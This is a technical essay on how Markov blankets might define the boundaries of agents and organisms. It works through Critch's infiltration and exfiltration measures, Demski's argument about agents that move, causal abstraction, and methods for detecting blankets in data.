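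Another commentary argued that a general theory of agenthood shouldn't be expected to provide a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to suspect instrumentalism. This seems right. We might ask which parts of Otto's situation share a metabolism, or which parts somebody could damage to make him lose the address. The notebook is outside the boundary that answers the first question and inside the one that answers the second. Both questions have factual answers that we could get wrong, so having to choose a question doesn't make the answer arbitrary. But this defence gives up the hope that blankets alone could identify the agent, and it is close to Clark's position that our interests select the boundary.

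A further commentary located the difference in the model instead of the blanket. On this view there is only one kind of blanket, and whether we can interpret it as a physical boundary depends on the model that determines it. The commentary also considers when a blanket could be a boundary in space. The blanket in Friston's soup surrounds the internal particles, whereas the blanket between the two connected neurons matches neither cell's membrane. This proposal avoids needing two technical terms, but we would still have to justify the choice of model.

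The most constructive commentary argued that the blanket relevant to cognition is in the agent's own model of itself and the world. Its reasoning depends on the difference between observing and intervening. If a light comes on by itself, you may infer that somebody else is at home, but not if you turned it on, and you shouldn't expect turning it on to make somebody appear. Even rats respond differently to a light or noise depending on whether they caused it by pressing a button.

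If the animal in the food example released the scent itself and then took it as a sign of food, it would make the same mistake. To avoid this, the animal has to model its own actions as interventions, which requires some way of separating them from the rest of the world. The commentators argue that the free energy principle does not account for this, because it represents the world only through statistical links between internal and external states.

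The proposal improves on the other criteria because it makes the boundary depend on how the agent works, not only on what an investigator finds interesting. It also allows the agent to be wrong about its boundary, as people are when they feel a limb they have lost. But it can't be the first step in finding an agent, because to read a self-model out of the molecules in a pond, we would already need to know which molecules carry it. The commentators themselves say that where we draw a system's boundary depends on the modeller's goal, because one agent's intervention is just another event in the world for a different agent.

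Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) organised their reply to the commentaries, *The Emperor Is Naked*, around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits people to believing about the world, and what they can explain. They ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle, so the commentaries do not seem to have softened their view. By 2025 some people who use blankets to search for objects had accepted a central part of the criticism. Beck and Ramstead conceded that a blanket only indicates one possible way of dividing a system, so a search for objects needs some further reason to prefer one division to another.

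## How can a leaky boundary be measured?

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) shows that no organism separates itself completely from its surroundings. Viruses, for example, get past a person's defences, and electrical activity in the brain spreads beyond the skull. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) claims that the only exact physical blanket is the light cone, the limit that the speed of light sets on what can affect what. If every real boundary leaks, a yes-or-no test will reject them all.

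In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed measuring the leak. He wanted a definition of a living system's boundary that would cover cell membranes, fences and national borders, and he hoped that AI systems could learn to respect such boundaries. His definition has four parts:

1. A living system is part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else, in the causal sense.
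3. The boundary has an active part, through which influence flows outward, and a passive part, through which it flows inward.
4. The boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep all four of these statements true.

Critch calls the interior the "viscera". His viscera, environment, active boundary and passive boundary correspond to internal, external, active and sensory states.

### The world and its four components

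Critch models the whole world as a Markov chain. Each state describes the world in full detail, and the future depends on the past only through the present state. The model has a probability distribution over starting states and a rule for moving from one state to the next, which together determine how probable each complete history is. He deliberately leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, and doesn't expect the omission to make the concept useless.

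The four components must together cover the whole state of the world, without counting anything twice. They don't have to be regions of space, so the number of possible divisions is huge. For example, a world of four bits has 16 possible states, and we can assign the bits to the four roles in 24 ways. But if each role can go to any yes-or-no feature of the world, as long as the four features together identify its state, there are about 1.3 trillion ways.

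From one step to the next, the four arrows that Friston's scheme forbids should be absent: external to internal, external to active, internal to sensory, and internal to external. Critch requires them to be only approximately absent, and measures the approximation with two quantities:

infiltration = I(next internal, next active; external | internal, active, sensory)

exfiltration = I(next sensory, next external; internal | active, sensory, external)

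Infiltration is the number of bits that the external state provides about what the system will do next, to someone who already knows the system's own present state, including its senses. Exfiltration is the same measure in the opposite direction. Light reaching someone's brain through their eyes doesn't count as infiltration. Reading their mind would count as exfiltration, but hearing words they choose to speak wouldn't. Each quantity has one value per time step, and Critch leaves open whether to combine the values using an average, a discounted average or the maximum.

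A system with memory can meet these conditions, because they take the present internal state as given. The squirrel's memory of its nut broke the independence between inside and outside at a single moment. But the nut's location doesn't help predict the squirrel's next internal state if we already know what the squirrel remembers, so the memory causes no infiltration.

### A leak of known size

Suppose each of the four components is a single bit. At each step, the external bit is a new fair coin toss, the sensory bit copies the previous external bit, and the active bit copies the previous internal bit. The internal bit copies the previous sensory bit with probability 1 − q and the previous external bit with probability q.

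To somebody who knows the sensory bit but not the external one, the next internal bit will differ from the sensory bit with probability q/2, because a leak changes the result only when the two bits differ, which happens half the time. The remaining uncertainty is h(q/2), where h is the entropy of a biased coin:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Now suppose they also learn the external bit. If it matches the sensory bit, they can predict the next internal bit with certainty. If it doesn't, the uncertainty is h(q). These cases are equally likely, so

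infiltration = h(q/2) − h(q)/2.

| Probability of a leak, q | Infiltration (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 |

Exfiltration is zero throughout, because the internal bit has no direct effect on the next sensory or external bit.

If a leak has a small probability q at each step, infiltration is about q/2 bits, so a rare leak scores close to zero however much damage it does. A leak on one step in a thousand scores about 0.0005 bits. Taking the maximum over time doesn't help, because the value at each step is already an average over everything that could happen at that step.

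The measured infiltration also depends on the length of a time step. Critch suggests that later work could make this length adjustable, but doubts that this is crucial. Suppose the boundary is perfect (q = 0), but we record the world only at every second step. Between recordings, the external bit passes through the sensory bit to the internal one, so the recorded infiltration is 1 bit, the same as with no boundary at all.

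### Decisions that preserve the boundary

The fourth part of the definition relies on decision rules, which take the present internal, active and sensory states and give probabilities for the next internal and active states. A decision rule ignores the external state, although the true probabilities may depend on it. Critch calls the mismatch between the rule's probabilities and the true ones the description error. He suggests two ways to measure it but doesn't insist on either. One is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits of surprise from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. The other is an average Wasserstein distance, which suits cases where there is a natural distance between states.

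If the description error is zero, the rule gives the true probabilities without using the external state. That state therefore adds no information, and infiltration is zero. With the first measure, we can say more:

description error = infiltration + the rule's average divergence from the best rule.

The best rule averages the true probabilities over the possible external states. When q is 0.1, it gives a 0.95 probability that the next internal bit will match the sensory bit, and its error is 0.052 bits, which equals the infiltration. A rule that gives a probability of 0.9 instead has an error of 0.076 bits. Infiltration is therefore the part of the error that no decision rule can remove.

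Critch stresses that a low error means only that the rule describes the system's decisions well, not that the decisions are good. The rule must also keep working over time. If the total error over a period is small, infiltration must have stayed low throughout, and the system's own actions can't have done much to undermine the rule. A cell that dissolved its own membrane would soon stop fitting its old rule, because its surroundings would begin to act on its interior directly. Critch includes this requirement because systems that perpetuate themselves last longer, so there are more of them to find.

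The surroundings have a matching "situation rule", which predicts the next sensory and external states without using the internal state. The rule works well only if exfiltration is low and the surroundings don't undermine it. Critch calls such surroundings hospitable and suggests defining a niche this way. An organism survives only if both rules remain roughly valid.

Crossing a boundary is not always harmful. Critch describes two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses both boundaries, but he doesn't count it as a violation if each organism's decision rule led it to open up. Harm can also occur without infiltration. A comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* points out that knowing an attacker can reach you only through the expected channels is little comfort. For example, a lie can harm someone who hears and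 believes it, but it contributes nothing to infiltration because it arrives through the senses.

### Why Critch departed from Friston

After finishing his second draft, Critch found a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston that divides a system in nearly the same way. He was encouraged by the resemblance, but he rejected the book's assumption that organisms minimise free energy, for three reasons:

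- Many organisms look for an option that is good enough, not the best one.
- Organisms can bargain collectively to save energy and spend it on other goals, and a theory that assumes minimisation overlooks this.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

The first reason is less persuasive against Friston's claim that systems only *appear* to minimise free energy, because that claim doesn't require them to search for a minimum. The third reason shows a clearer difference. In the example with bits, the sensory bit is a fair coin toss, so its average surprise is 1 bit whatever the system does. Yet if q is 0, a single decision rule describes the system perfectly at every step.

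### Garrabrant's comments

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant agreed with most of Critch's proposal and particularly liked the direction of the arrows. He had been treating boundaries as symmetric, since an ordinary blanket still separates the two sides if we swap the labels "internal" and "external". Infiltration and exfiltration, by contrast, can differ, as they do in the example.

Garrabrant objected to dividing the boundary into active and passive parts, because both sides might control some features, or neither might. He proposed defining the active part as the smallest one that contains all the information flowing from the inside, and the sensory part as the smallest one that contains all the information flowing from the outside. These parts could overlap. Critch replied that his definition requires each feature only to be *primarily* under one side's control. He suggested determining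 which side that is with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this would produce a division but doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

If both sides control a boundary feature equally, relabelling it from active to sensory moves the leak from one measure to the other without reducing it. Suppose all the present bits are fair and independent, and one boundary bit's next value copies the internal bit or the external bit with equal probability. If we call this boundary bit active, infiltration is 0.311 bits. If we call it sensory, infiltration is zero and exfiltration is 0.311 bits.

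In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant also distinguishes two ways to draw a boundary. We can sort objects into those inside and outside, or we can split the world's state into features of the inside and features of the outside. He prefers the second, because we can't define the boundary of a meme or an algorithm by listing atoms. Critch agreed with the distinction, but wanted "boundary" to cover both kinds, including social boundaries. Garrabrant thinks of a thick boundary as belonging to both the inside and the outside, and describes maintaining one as preserving privacy and free will, which correspond to low exfiltration and low infiltration respectively.

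His deeper disagreement is about time. He distrusts models in which an agent persists along a single timeline, and suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary. That suggestion is closer to the separation over whole histories than to Critch's one-step measures.

### Which histories count as possible?

Infiltration is an average over possible histories, so its value depends on how probable each history is. Dalcy, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, ran into this problem with a plan to train neural networks to find divisions with little leakage. Dalcy planned to test the networks on cellular automata, grids of cells that follow fixed local rules. Some patterns in these grids, such as gliders, hold together as they move.

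Suppose that in every possible history, a glider crosses an empty grid. So little happens that many divisions unrelated to the glider may also have low leakage. Including histories in which bullets or other patterns threaten the glider would make the test more demanding, but somebody would have to choose the threats and their probabilities.

The example with bits has the same problem. Suppose the external bit now flips with probability f at each step and otherwise keeps its value. The other rules stay the same. Infiltration becomes h(fq) − f · h(q).

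| Chance that the external bit flips, f | Infiltration when q = 0.1 | Infiltration when q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the internal bit always bypasses the senses. But if the outside never changes, infiltration is still zero, because the sensory bit already reveals the external bit. Passive observation missed this same hidden leak in the food example. If nothing in the world changes, all 1.3 trillion divisions of a four-bit world have zero infiltration and exfiltration.

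Dalcy concluded that the probabilities should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and that the search should start from a causal model and use interventions.

In Critch's framework, the world has one distribution over starting states and one transition rule. Together these fix the probabilities, so nobody has to choose them. This answers the objection as far as the definition is concerned, but it helps little in practice, because nobody knows the actual world's distribution and anyone who simulates a cellular automaton has to pick one.

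We could instead rely on the transition rule and give every possible state some weight. The average would then include cases in which the sensory and external bits differ, which would expose the leak in the table's bottom row. Critch's condition for zero description error already requires the decision rule to match the true probabilities for every combination of states. But an average divergence leaves out combinations that never occur, so it satisfies his condition only if every combination has some weight.

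Weighting every state conflicts with the fourth part of the definition. Any organism that can die could enter states in which its membrane is torn and its surroundings act directly on its interior. It survives by avoiding those states, so a measure of its boundary should give more weight to the states that its behaviour leads to. Dalcy's proposal suits this purpose because it includes the threats that the world can produce and lets the organism respond to them.

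The choice of histories can hide a leak but not create one. If the description of the world is complete and infiltration is positive, the transition rule must depend on the external state. If the description is incomplete, even a positive value may mislead. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) notes that mutual information can result from a common input, and that predictive information and causal effect are not generally interchangeable. It instead measures, in cellular automata, how reliably an intervention on one side of a chosen boundary shows up on the other.

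### The same conditions in later work

Other writers have since used similar one-step conditions, often without any measure of leakage. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) describes an agent and an environment that affect each other only through "ports", which are functions of their states. The agent's next state is independent of the environment's present state, given the agent's present state and the environment's port. The same condition holds with the agent and environment swapped. If we take the active state as the agent's port and the sensory state as the environment's, these are exactly the conditions for zero infiltration and zero exfiltration.

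Fagan also requires the next states of the agent and the environment to be independent, given the present state of both. Critch's measures don't require this. In the earlier example where a single coin toss sets the next state of both parts, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, although the parts share one bit of information at every step. Without Fagan's condition, zero leakage at each step doesn't guarantee the separation over whole histories that *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) and other work on the free energy principle use.

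*From monoliths to modules* (2025) represents an agent by the probabilities of its next action and internal state, given its present observation and internal state. This has nearly the same form as Critch's decision rule, which can also use the present action. A matching set of probabilities describes the environment, as Critch's situation rule does. But the environment produces an observation in the same time step as the action that prompts it, whereas in Critch's model it can't respond until the next step.

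Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also treats separation as a matter of degree. He assigns each point in space a value between 0 and 1 that measures how independent the inside and outside are, given a local blanket. Critch's measure instead gives one value at each time step for a chosen division.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines a "boundaried Markov process" as a finite part of the world whose next state depends only on its own present state and that of a boundary. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is black or white and its next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Those eight cells form the boundary for one step. For two steps the boundary grows to 24 cells, because the outer 16 can affect the neighbours in the first step, and the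 neighbours can affect the cell in the second. This corresponds exactly to the problem with the length of a step.

They prove that a program running inside such a world is equivalent to an agent with memory acting in a partly observable world, if the program's inputs coincide with the boundary of its internal state. They also show that *every* finite set of cells has a boundary. In the Game of Life, this is a serious problem for Critch's definition. Any cell can be called internal, its eight neighbours active, and the 16 cells around those sensory. The next states of the internal and active cells depend only on these 25 cells, and no sensory or external cell responds directly to the internal cell. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore exactly zero, whatever histories we count as possible, and the game's own rules provide a decision rule that always fits perfectly.

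The same construction works for any patch of cells with two rings around it, even an empty patch. No set of histories can rule out these boundaries, because influences travel only one cell per step, though Dalcy expected a richer set to rule out accidental boundaries. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish a glider from the empty grid around it, and a fixed patch can't follow the glider as it moves. Critch could exclude empty patches by restricting which decision rules count, but he leaves that choice open.

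Fagan uses a separate criterion, under which an agent's boundary is the smallest one that maximises two efficiencies: the goal-directed work the system does per unit of information it irreversibly processes, and the work it does per unit it preserves. An empty patch does no such work, so it would not qualify. But Fagan measures work relative to a goal, so we have to specify the goal before we can find the boundary.

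## Can a blanket follow an agent that moves?

A fixed patch of cells in the Game of Life can't follow a glider. But an unrolled graph has a separate copy of each cell for every moment, so we can pick the middle cell at one moment and the cell to its right at the next. This lets us draw a boundary around anything that stands still or moves on a schedule.

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski argues that this freedom is not enough, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the graph has one node for each small region of space and time. An agent's path usually depends on what it meets, and the graph covers all of its possible paths at once. A structural blanket is a set of nodes in the graph, so it stays the same whichever path the agent takes. An inside wide enough for every path will include places where the agent isn't, and a narrower one will sometimes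 miss the agent.

Finding out which way the agent went doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model's probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once we know every value, all the variables are trivially independent of each other, so any set of nodes would count as a blanket.

### Three cells

Three cells in a row are enough to show the problem. An agent carrying one bit of memory starts in the middle cell, and the left and right cells each contain one bit of surroundings. A one-bit signal sends the agent left or right, and the agent swaps places with the bit in that cell. All four bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

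After the move, the right cell holds the agent's memory half the time and its surroundings the other half. The table shows the leakage, by Critch's measures, under several ways of labelling the cells. The middle cell counts as internal before the move, and the signal counts as a sensory state.

| Cells labelled internal after the move | Is the agent inside? | Surroundings inside | Infiltration (bits) | Exfiltration (bits) |
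|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | never | none | 0 | 1 |
| right | half the time | one cell, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| left and right | always | one cell | 1 | 0 |
| all three | always | two cells | 2 | 0 |
| whichever cell the agent entered | always | none | 0 | 0 |

Each cell of surroundings inside the boundary adds one bit of infiltration, because its contents came from outside. Whenever the boundary misses the agent, the agent's memory is outside, which adds one bit of exfiltration. The two measures add up to at least one bit for all eight fixed choices of cells. Only the last row, which isn't a fixed choice of cells, has no leakage.

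Demski considered solving this by building a graph with a node for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is. Such a graph has a suitable blanket, but whoever draws it must already have picked out the agent, so the blanket isn't needed for that.

### A blanket that is not a set of nodes

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that Demski was using too narrow a notion of a blanket. In his view, a blanket can be any quantity that makes one group of variables independent of another, even if it is not a node of the graph. "The contents of the cell where the agent stands" is such a quantity. We can calculate it from the three cells and the signal, although no single cell always contains it.

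Suppose the agent's next action matches its memory nine times in ten. Once we know the contents of the cell where the agent stands, nothing else in this small world helps predict the action. If we know only the contents of the right-hand cell, the rest of the world still provides 0.41 bits of information about the action.

Demski accepted the point. He marked his essay "no longer endorsed" and later explained that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Eisenstat's argument still holds for structural blankets in a graph of places, but Demski withdrew the general claim that agents' boundaries can't be Markov blankets. Critch's definition already allowed them to be, since his four components can be any features of the world's state.

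The two still disagreed about what the argument had shown. Wentworth thought it was basically correct that the simplest set-up lacks some information about where the agent is. He reasoned that if we knew which quantity was the blanket, we would presumably already know the agent's location. Demski denied this, arguing that he could know that the temperature and lighting at the surface of somebody's skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

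Demski seems to be right about that, just as "the tallest person in the room" is a clear description even if we don't know who it is. But somebody still has to supply the description. In the three-cell example, we could avoid mentioning the agent by saying "the outer cell on the side that the signal indicates", but we would only think to single out that cell if we knew how the agent responds to the signal.

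A search for low leakage wouldn't necessarily find it either. If labels can move, a label can follow the bit of surroundings that began in the left cell. That bit stays there if the agent goes right and moves to the middle if the agent goes left. This label also has zero infiltration and zero exfiltration, and it fits a pebble that the agent pushes aside just as well as the last row of the table fits the agent.

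### Losing track of input and output

Wentworth's reply only partly satisfied Eisenstat. Demski reports that Eisenstat thought it raised further questions, because a blanket built from the nodes of a causal graph has useful properties that an arbitrary quantity may lack. Demski guessed that the important properties are causal. He aimed his essay mainly at Critch, who wants to distinguish what enters an agent from what leaves it.

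For example, suppose a blanket consists of two numbers, a sensory state s and an active state a. The sum s + a and the difference s − a form an equally good blanket, because anyone who knows them can work out s and a. The independence across the blanket is the same. But neither the sum nor the difference is an input or an output. The effect of raising the sum by 1 depends on whether an experimenter raises s, which changes what the agent senses, or a, which changes what the agent does to the world.

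*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes the same difficulty with a total T = H + L, where H and L have different effects on a third variable. If each unit of H raises that variable and each unit of L lowers it by the same amount, then H = 3 and L = 1 has the opposite effect to H = 1 and L = 3, even though T is 4 in both cases. Setting T to 4 is therefore not a definite intervention. If H and L had equal effects, only the total would matter, and T could serve as a causal variable.

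### Causal abstraction

A commenter on Demski's essay suggested using causal abstraction to recover the distinction between input and output. A causal abstraction links a fine causal model, such as one with a variable for each cell, to a coarse model whose variables summarise the fine ones. It uses two translations, one from fine states to coarse states, usually written τ, and one from fine interventions to coarse interventions, written ω. For every permitted fine intervention i, two routes have to lead to the same probabilities:

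τ(result of i in the fine model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model.

On the left, we intervene on the fine variables and then summarise what happens. On the right, we first translate the intervention and then use only the coarse model. If both procedures always give the same result, we can predict the effects of interventions without going back to the fine details.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give an example that replaces two groups of variables with their averages. An experimenter may set every variable in either group or both, which corresponds to setting one or both averages. Setting only some of the variables in a group is harder to translate into an intervention on its average. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls this a partial intervention on the coarse variable, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024)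 includes an example of a fine intervention with no coarse counterpart.

The moving agent causes a similar problem. Suppose the coarse model of the three cells has four variables: the agent's earlier memory, the signal, the agent's later memory, and the contents of the outer cell that the agent did not enter. We would like to set the later memory to 1 and leave everything else to its usual causes. Several interventions on the cells come close:

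- Setting the right cell to 1 works if the agent went right. If it went left, this changes the surroundings instead.
- Setting both outer cells to 1 always gives the agent the right memory, but it also changes the surroundings.
- Fixing the signal as well as one outer cell ensures that we reach the agent, but it also decides where the agent goes.
- Setting the middle cell before the move changes the earlier memory too.

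No intervention that sets fixed cells to fixed values changes the later memory alone.

How much this matters depends on which definition of abstraction we use. Exact transformation, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes as perhaps the weakest definition, compares the models only on a chosen list of interventions, so we can leave the troublesome ones off the list. Beckers and Halpern similarly restrict the interventions in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). Their fine model contains an object's velocity, height and mass, and their coarse model contains its energy. Setting the mass doesn't determine the energy, which also depends on velocity and height, so they get a sensible abstraction by not allowing interventions on mass.

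Their stronger definition requires every coarse intervention to have a fine counterpart, and the three cells fail that test. They also fail the "constructive" version in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), where each coarse variable has its own cluster of fine variables. The left and right cells would each have to belong to two clusters, one for the agent's memory and one for the surroundings.

We can repair this by allowing a more flexible intervention that puts a 1 in whichever outer cell the agent has entered. This intervention gives both outer cells a new rule instead of a constant value. It sets the later memory to 1 and leaves the signal, the earlier memory and the surroundings as they were, so the two routes agree. Some definitions allow such interventions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states the matching condition for "interventionals", a class that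 includes them.

A moving agent can therefore have proper causal variables, with inputs and outputs. A biologist intervenes in this way when she follows a swimming cell through a microscope and injects dye into it. She can follow the cell because she can see it. If we start from a list of variables and want to find out which of them make up an agent, we don't yet have the rule for following the agent that such an intervention needs.

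Searching through all possible translations until one fits would not solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments with non-linear translations, untrained networks with random weights scored over 80% on a measure of how often interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. A successful match is therefore informative only if we restrict the translation beforehand. Eisenstat's argument shows that allowing only fixed sets of nodes is too strict. "Find the agent's cell and read its contents" is a looser restriction, but the mathematics doesn't determine which translations we should allow.

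### Is it still the same blanket?

Even if we can find a blanket at every moment, we need a reason to treat the series of blankets as the history of one agent. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) complained that Friston had not given one. In the simulated soup, Friston's procedure recalculates the blanket as the particles move, and always labels exactly eight particles internal. Biehl points out that if the links within one cluster weaken while those within another strengthen, all eight labels can move to the other cluster at once. The procedure would still count this as the same blanket continuing.

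The scoring method could produce such a jump. If the soup contained two separate clusters, the leading eigenvector would normally give positive scores only to particles in the cluster with the larger eigenvalue. A few extra links in the other cluster could then move every label to that cluster. Biehl adds that Friston gives no rule for what happens when two blankets collide.

Biehl had also anticipated much of Eisenstat's argument. He held that a definition of an entity is wrong if it rules out something that some agents do. A glider can take different paths in different histories, and presumably so can a fish in an aquarium. A set of variables is the same in every history, and only its values differ, so he concluded that an entity can't in general be a set of variables.

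He considered renaming the cells so that a moving pattern appears to stand still. This works for a single known path. It fails if two possible paths share a cell at one moment and separate later, as they do for the agent in the three cells, because the new names would have to follow both.

Biehl instead defines entities as patterns of particular values at particular places and times. A pattern qualifies if, however we divide it into parts, the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent. He compares this to a soap bubble, where any part makes the rest more likely to be there. Since a pattern can extend through time, we can use the same test to determine what belongs together at one moment and from one moment to the next.

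In one history of the three cells, the agent's memory is 1 and it goes right. The pattern "middle cell 1, then right cell 1" has probability 0.375, compared with 0.25 if its parts were independent, so it qualifies as an entity. If the left cell also contains a 1 by chance, the pattern "middle cell 1, then left cell 1" qualifies too, because it has the same two probabilities, although the agent never went left. If we add the signal to both patterns, only the correct one still passes. But Biehl's definition accepts every pattern that passes, so the false pattern without the signal remains an entity. He presents the test as a first candidate and does not claim it is the only reasonable one.

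He also discusses an alternative from Randall Beer, who studied patterns in the Game of Life. Beer identifies a pattern by how its parts and processes keep regenerating one another, and the pattern persists as long as this organisation recurs. On a strict reading, a glider that is briefly disturbed and then recovers would be a new entity. Beer considered a looser rule under which any self-renewing organisation would preserve identity, but a blinker, a pattern that flips back and forth on the spot, could then turn into a glider and remain the same thing.

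### Organisms that replace their matter

Eisenstat's argument assumes that the nodes are places. If they are particles, as in Friston's soup, position is a property of each particle, and a body that always consists of the same particles can move without changing its set of nodes. This helps with a billiard ball but not with an organism, which constantly exchanges particles with its surroundings.

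In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, Nave (2022) argues that living things differ from machines because they keep destroying and rebuilding their boundaries. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, replaces its entire membrane in an estimated four to ten minutes, and this turnover is part of how it crawls. She thinks cells are much more like the candle flames that Friston excluded than like the coupled pendulums he compares them to.

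We could define the nodes as functional parts, such as "the membrane", and let the molecules that make up each part change. Nave accepts that such a blanket might describe something real. But we would first have to explain how to recognise the parts while their material is being replaced, and she doubts that the blanket would add much after that. Ignoring turnover is reasonable in a model of how an organism regulates its temperature, but harder to justify in a general theory of life, because an organism's structure depends on the activity that the structure makes possible. A cell that stops working soon falls apart, whereas the beam that connects pendulums remains when they stop swinging.

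Beck and Ramstead, whose search algorithm allows labels to move, identify an object by how its boundary behaves. Two objects whose boundaries follow the same path have the same effect on their surroundings, whatever is inside them. By this standard, replacing every molecule in a membrane makes no difference as long as the membrane behaves as before. This is a good account of when two objects are of the same *type*, but it doesn't establish that the bacterium we see now is the one we saw an hour ago, because two bacteria of the same strain could meet the standard.

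Adaptation can change an organism's material. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, notes that it can also change which variables are needed to describe the organism, what values they can take and how they are connected. The blankets before and after such a change would belong to different graphs, so we couldn't compare them node by node. The paper calls for a stronger formalism to handle these cases, and for independent evidence that a proposed blanket is biologically meaningful, for example that the organism uses it to measure and control what happens.

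## Can blankets be found in data?

Most of the examples so far began with a known graph. With real data, an investigator has to infer the independences from measurements. Statisticians routinely do this for a single variable, because its minimal blanket is the smallest set of other measurements that predicts it as well as all the others together. *Computational causal discovery for post-traumatic stress in police officers*, for example, uses minimal blankets to look for probable causes of the disorder. In such studies the target is chosen in advance, but someone searching for an agent also has to work out which variables are inside the blanket.

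The simplest method, total conditioning, puts two variables in each other's blankets if they are dependent given all the others. *Recursive Causal Discovery* (2024) notes that one test per pair is enough to find every variable's minimal blanket. A network of 20 variables needs 190 tests, but each test conditions on the other 18 variables. If those 18 are yes-or-no variables, they have 262,144 combinations of values, and an ordinary data set contains too few cases of each combination to compare.

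Other algorithms run more tests but condition on fewer variables. Grow-Shrink, which *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* describes, builds up the blanket gradually:

1. Rank the candidates, for instance by their mutual information with the target.
2. Add the first candidate that is still informative about the target, given those already chosen. Repeat until no such candidate remains.
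3. Remove any chosen variable that is uninformative given the rest.

In the food example, suppose the internal state is the target, the wind blows 30% of the time, and movement departs from its rule 10% of the time.

| Candidate | Bits about the internal state | Bits given those already chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.53 | 0.53 | added |
| Food | 0.17 | 0 | passed over |
| Movement | 0.08 | 0.03 | added |
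| Wind | 0 | 0.18 | added |

Keeping only the variables that correlate with the target would miss the wind. Grow-Shrink finds it by testing it again after adding movement to the set. In real data, a measured dependence is almost never exactly zero, so the investigator also has to choose a threshold below which it counts as zero.

Grow-Shrink fails on the example's original numbers, where the wind is a fair coin and movement always follows its rule. It adds smell and then stops, because neither movement nor wind by itself gives any further information about the internal state. But movement and wind together determine that state, so smell alone isn't a blanket.

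### Several minimal blankets

If faithfulness holds, a variable has exactly one minimal blanket, which consists of its parents, children and co-parents. Without faithfulness, it can have several. Geneticists encounter this problem when different sets of genes predict the same disease equally well. Statnikov and Aliferis proved in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010) that the sets that predict the disease as well as possible, with no redundant genes, are exactly its minimal blankets.

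The minimal blanket is unique if the probabilities have the "intersection property". Suppose food adds no information about the internal state once we know smell, and smell adds none once we know food. The property then requires that the two together give no information about the internal state. This fails if smell copies food exactly, because either one makes the other redundant, but ignoring both loses information.

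In that case, with movement still departing from its rule one time in ten, {smell, movement, wind} and {food, movement, wind} are both minimal blankets of the internal state, so the data can't show whether the blanket is at the nose or out at the food. Total conditioning does worse because it leaves out both smell and food, since each is redundant given the other, and returns {movement, wind}, which isn't a blanket.

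That mistake can serve as a test for whether there is more than one minimal blanket. Total conditioning selects the variables that every minimal blanket shares. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proves that there is a single minimal blanket if and only if these shared variables form a blanket by themselves. Here they don't, so there is more than one.

### When nobody names the inside

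*Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) extends the task from one variable to several, but somebody still has to choose those variables. Beck and Ramstead tried to remove that choice by looking for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. Checking every possible set of inside variables is infeasible, because the number of blankets grows combinatorially with the number of variables. It also wouldn't settle the choice, since every such set has a blanket.

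Their algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection, works as follows when there is one object:

1. The data are measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse.
2. The model assumes three small groups of hidden variables, which summarise what the external, blanket and internal elements are doing. Each group's next values are a linear function of the present values plus noise. The external and internal groups can't influence each other directly.
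3. Every element has a label at every moment: external, blanket or internal. The label determines which group of hidden variables drives the element's measurements. Labels can change, but an element can't go from external to internal without being part of the blanket in between.
4. The algorithm estimates the labels from the current hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, and then the strengths of the influences. It repeats this cycle until the estimates settle.
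5. Beck and Ramstead run the whole procedure at least ten times from different starting points and keep the run with the best score. The score rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity.

For example, suppose the internal, blanket and external variables predict readings of 5, 2 and 0, with a noise variance of 1, and an element reads 4. Based on the reading alone, the element is internal with probability 0.82. But suppose it was certainly external one step earlier, and that at each step an external element stays external with probability 0.9 and joins the blanket with probability 0.1. Then it can't be internal yet, and it is part of the blanket with probability 0.98. The algorithm also uses later readings, which could change this estimate.

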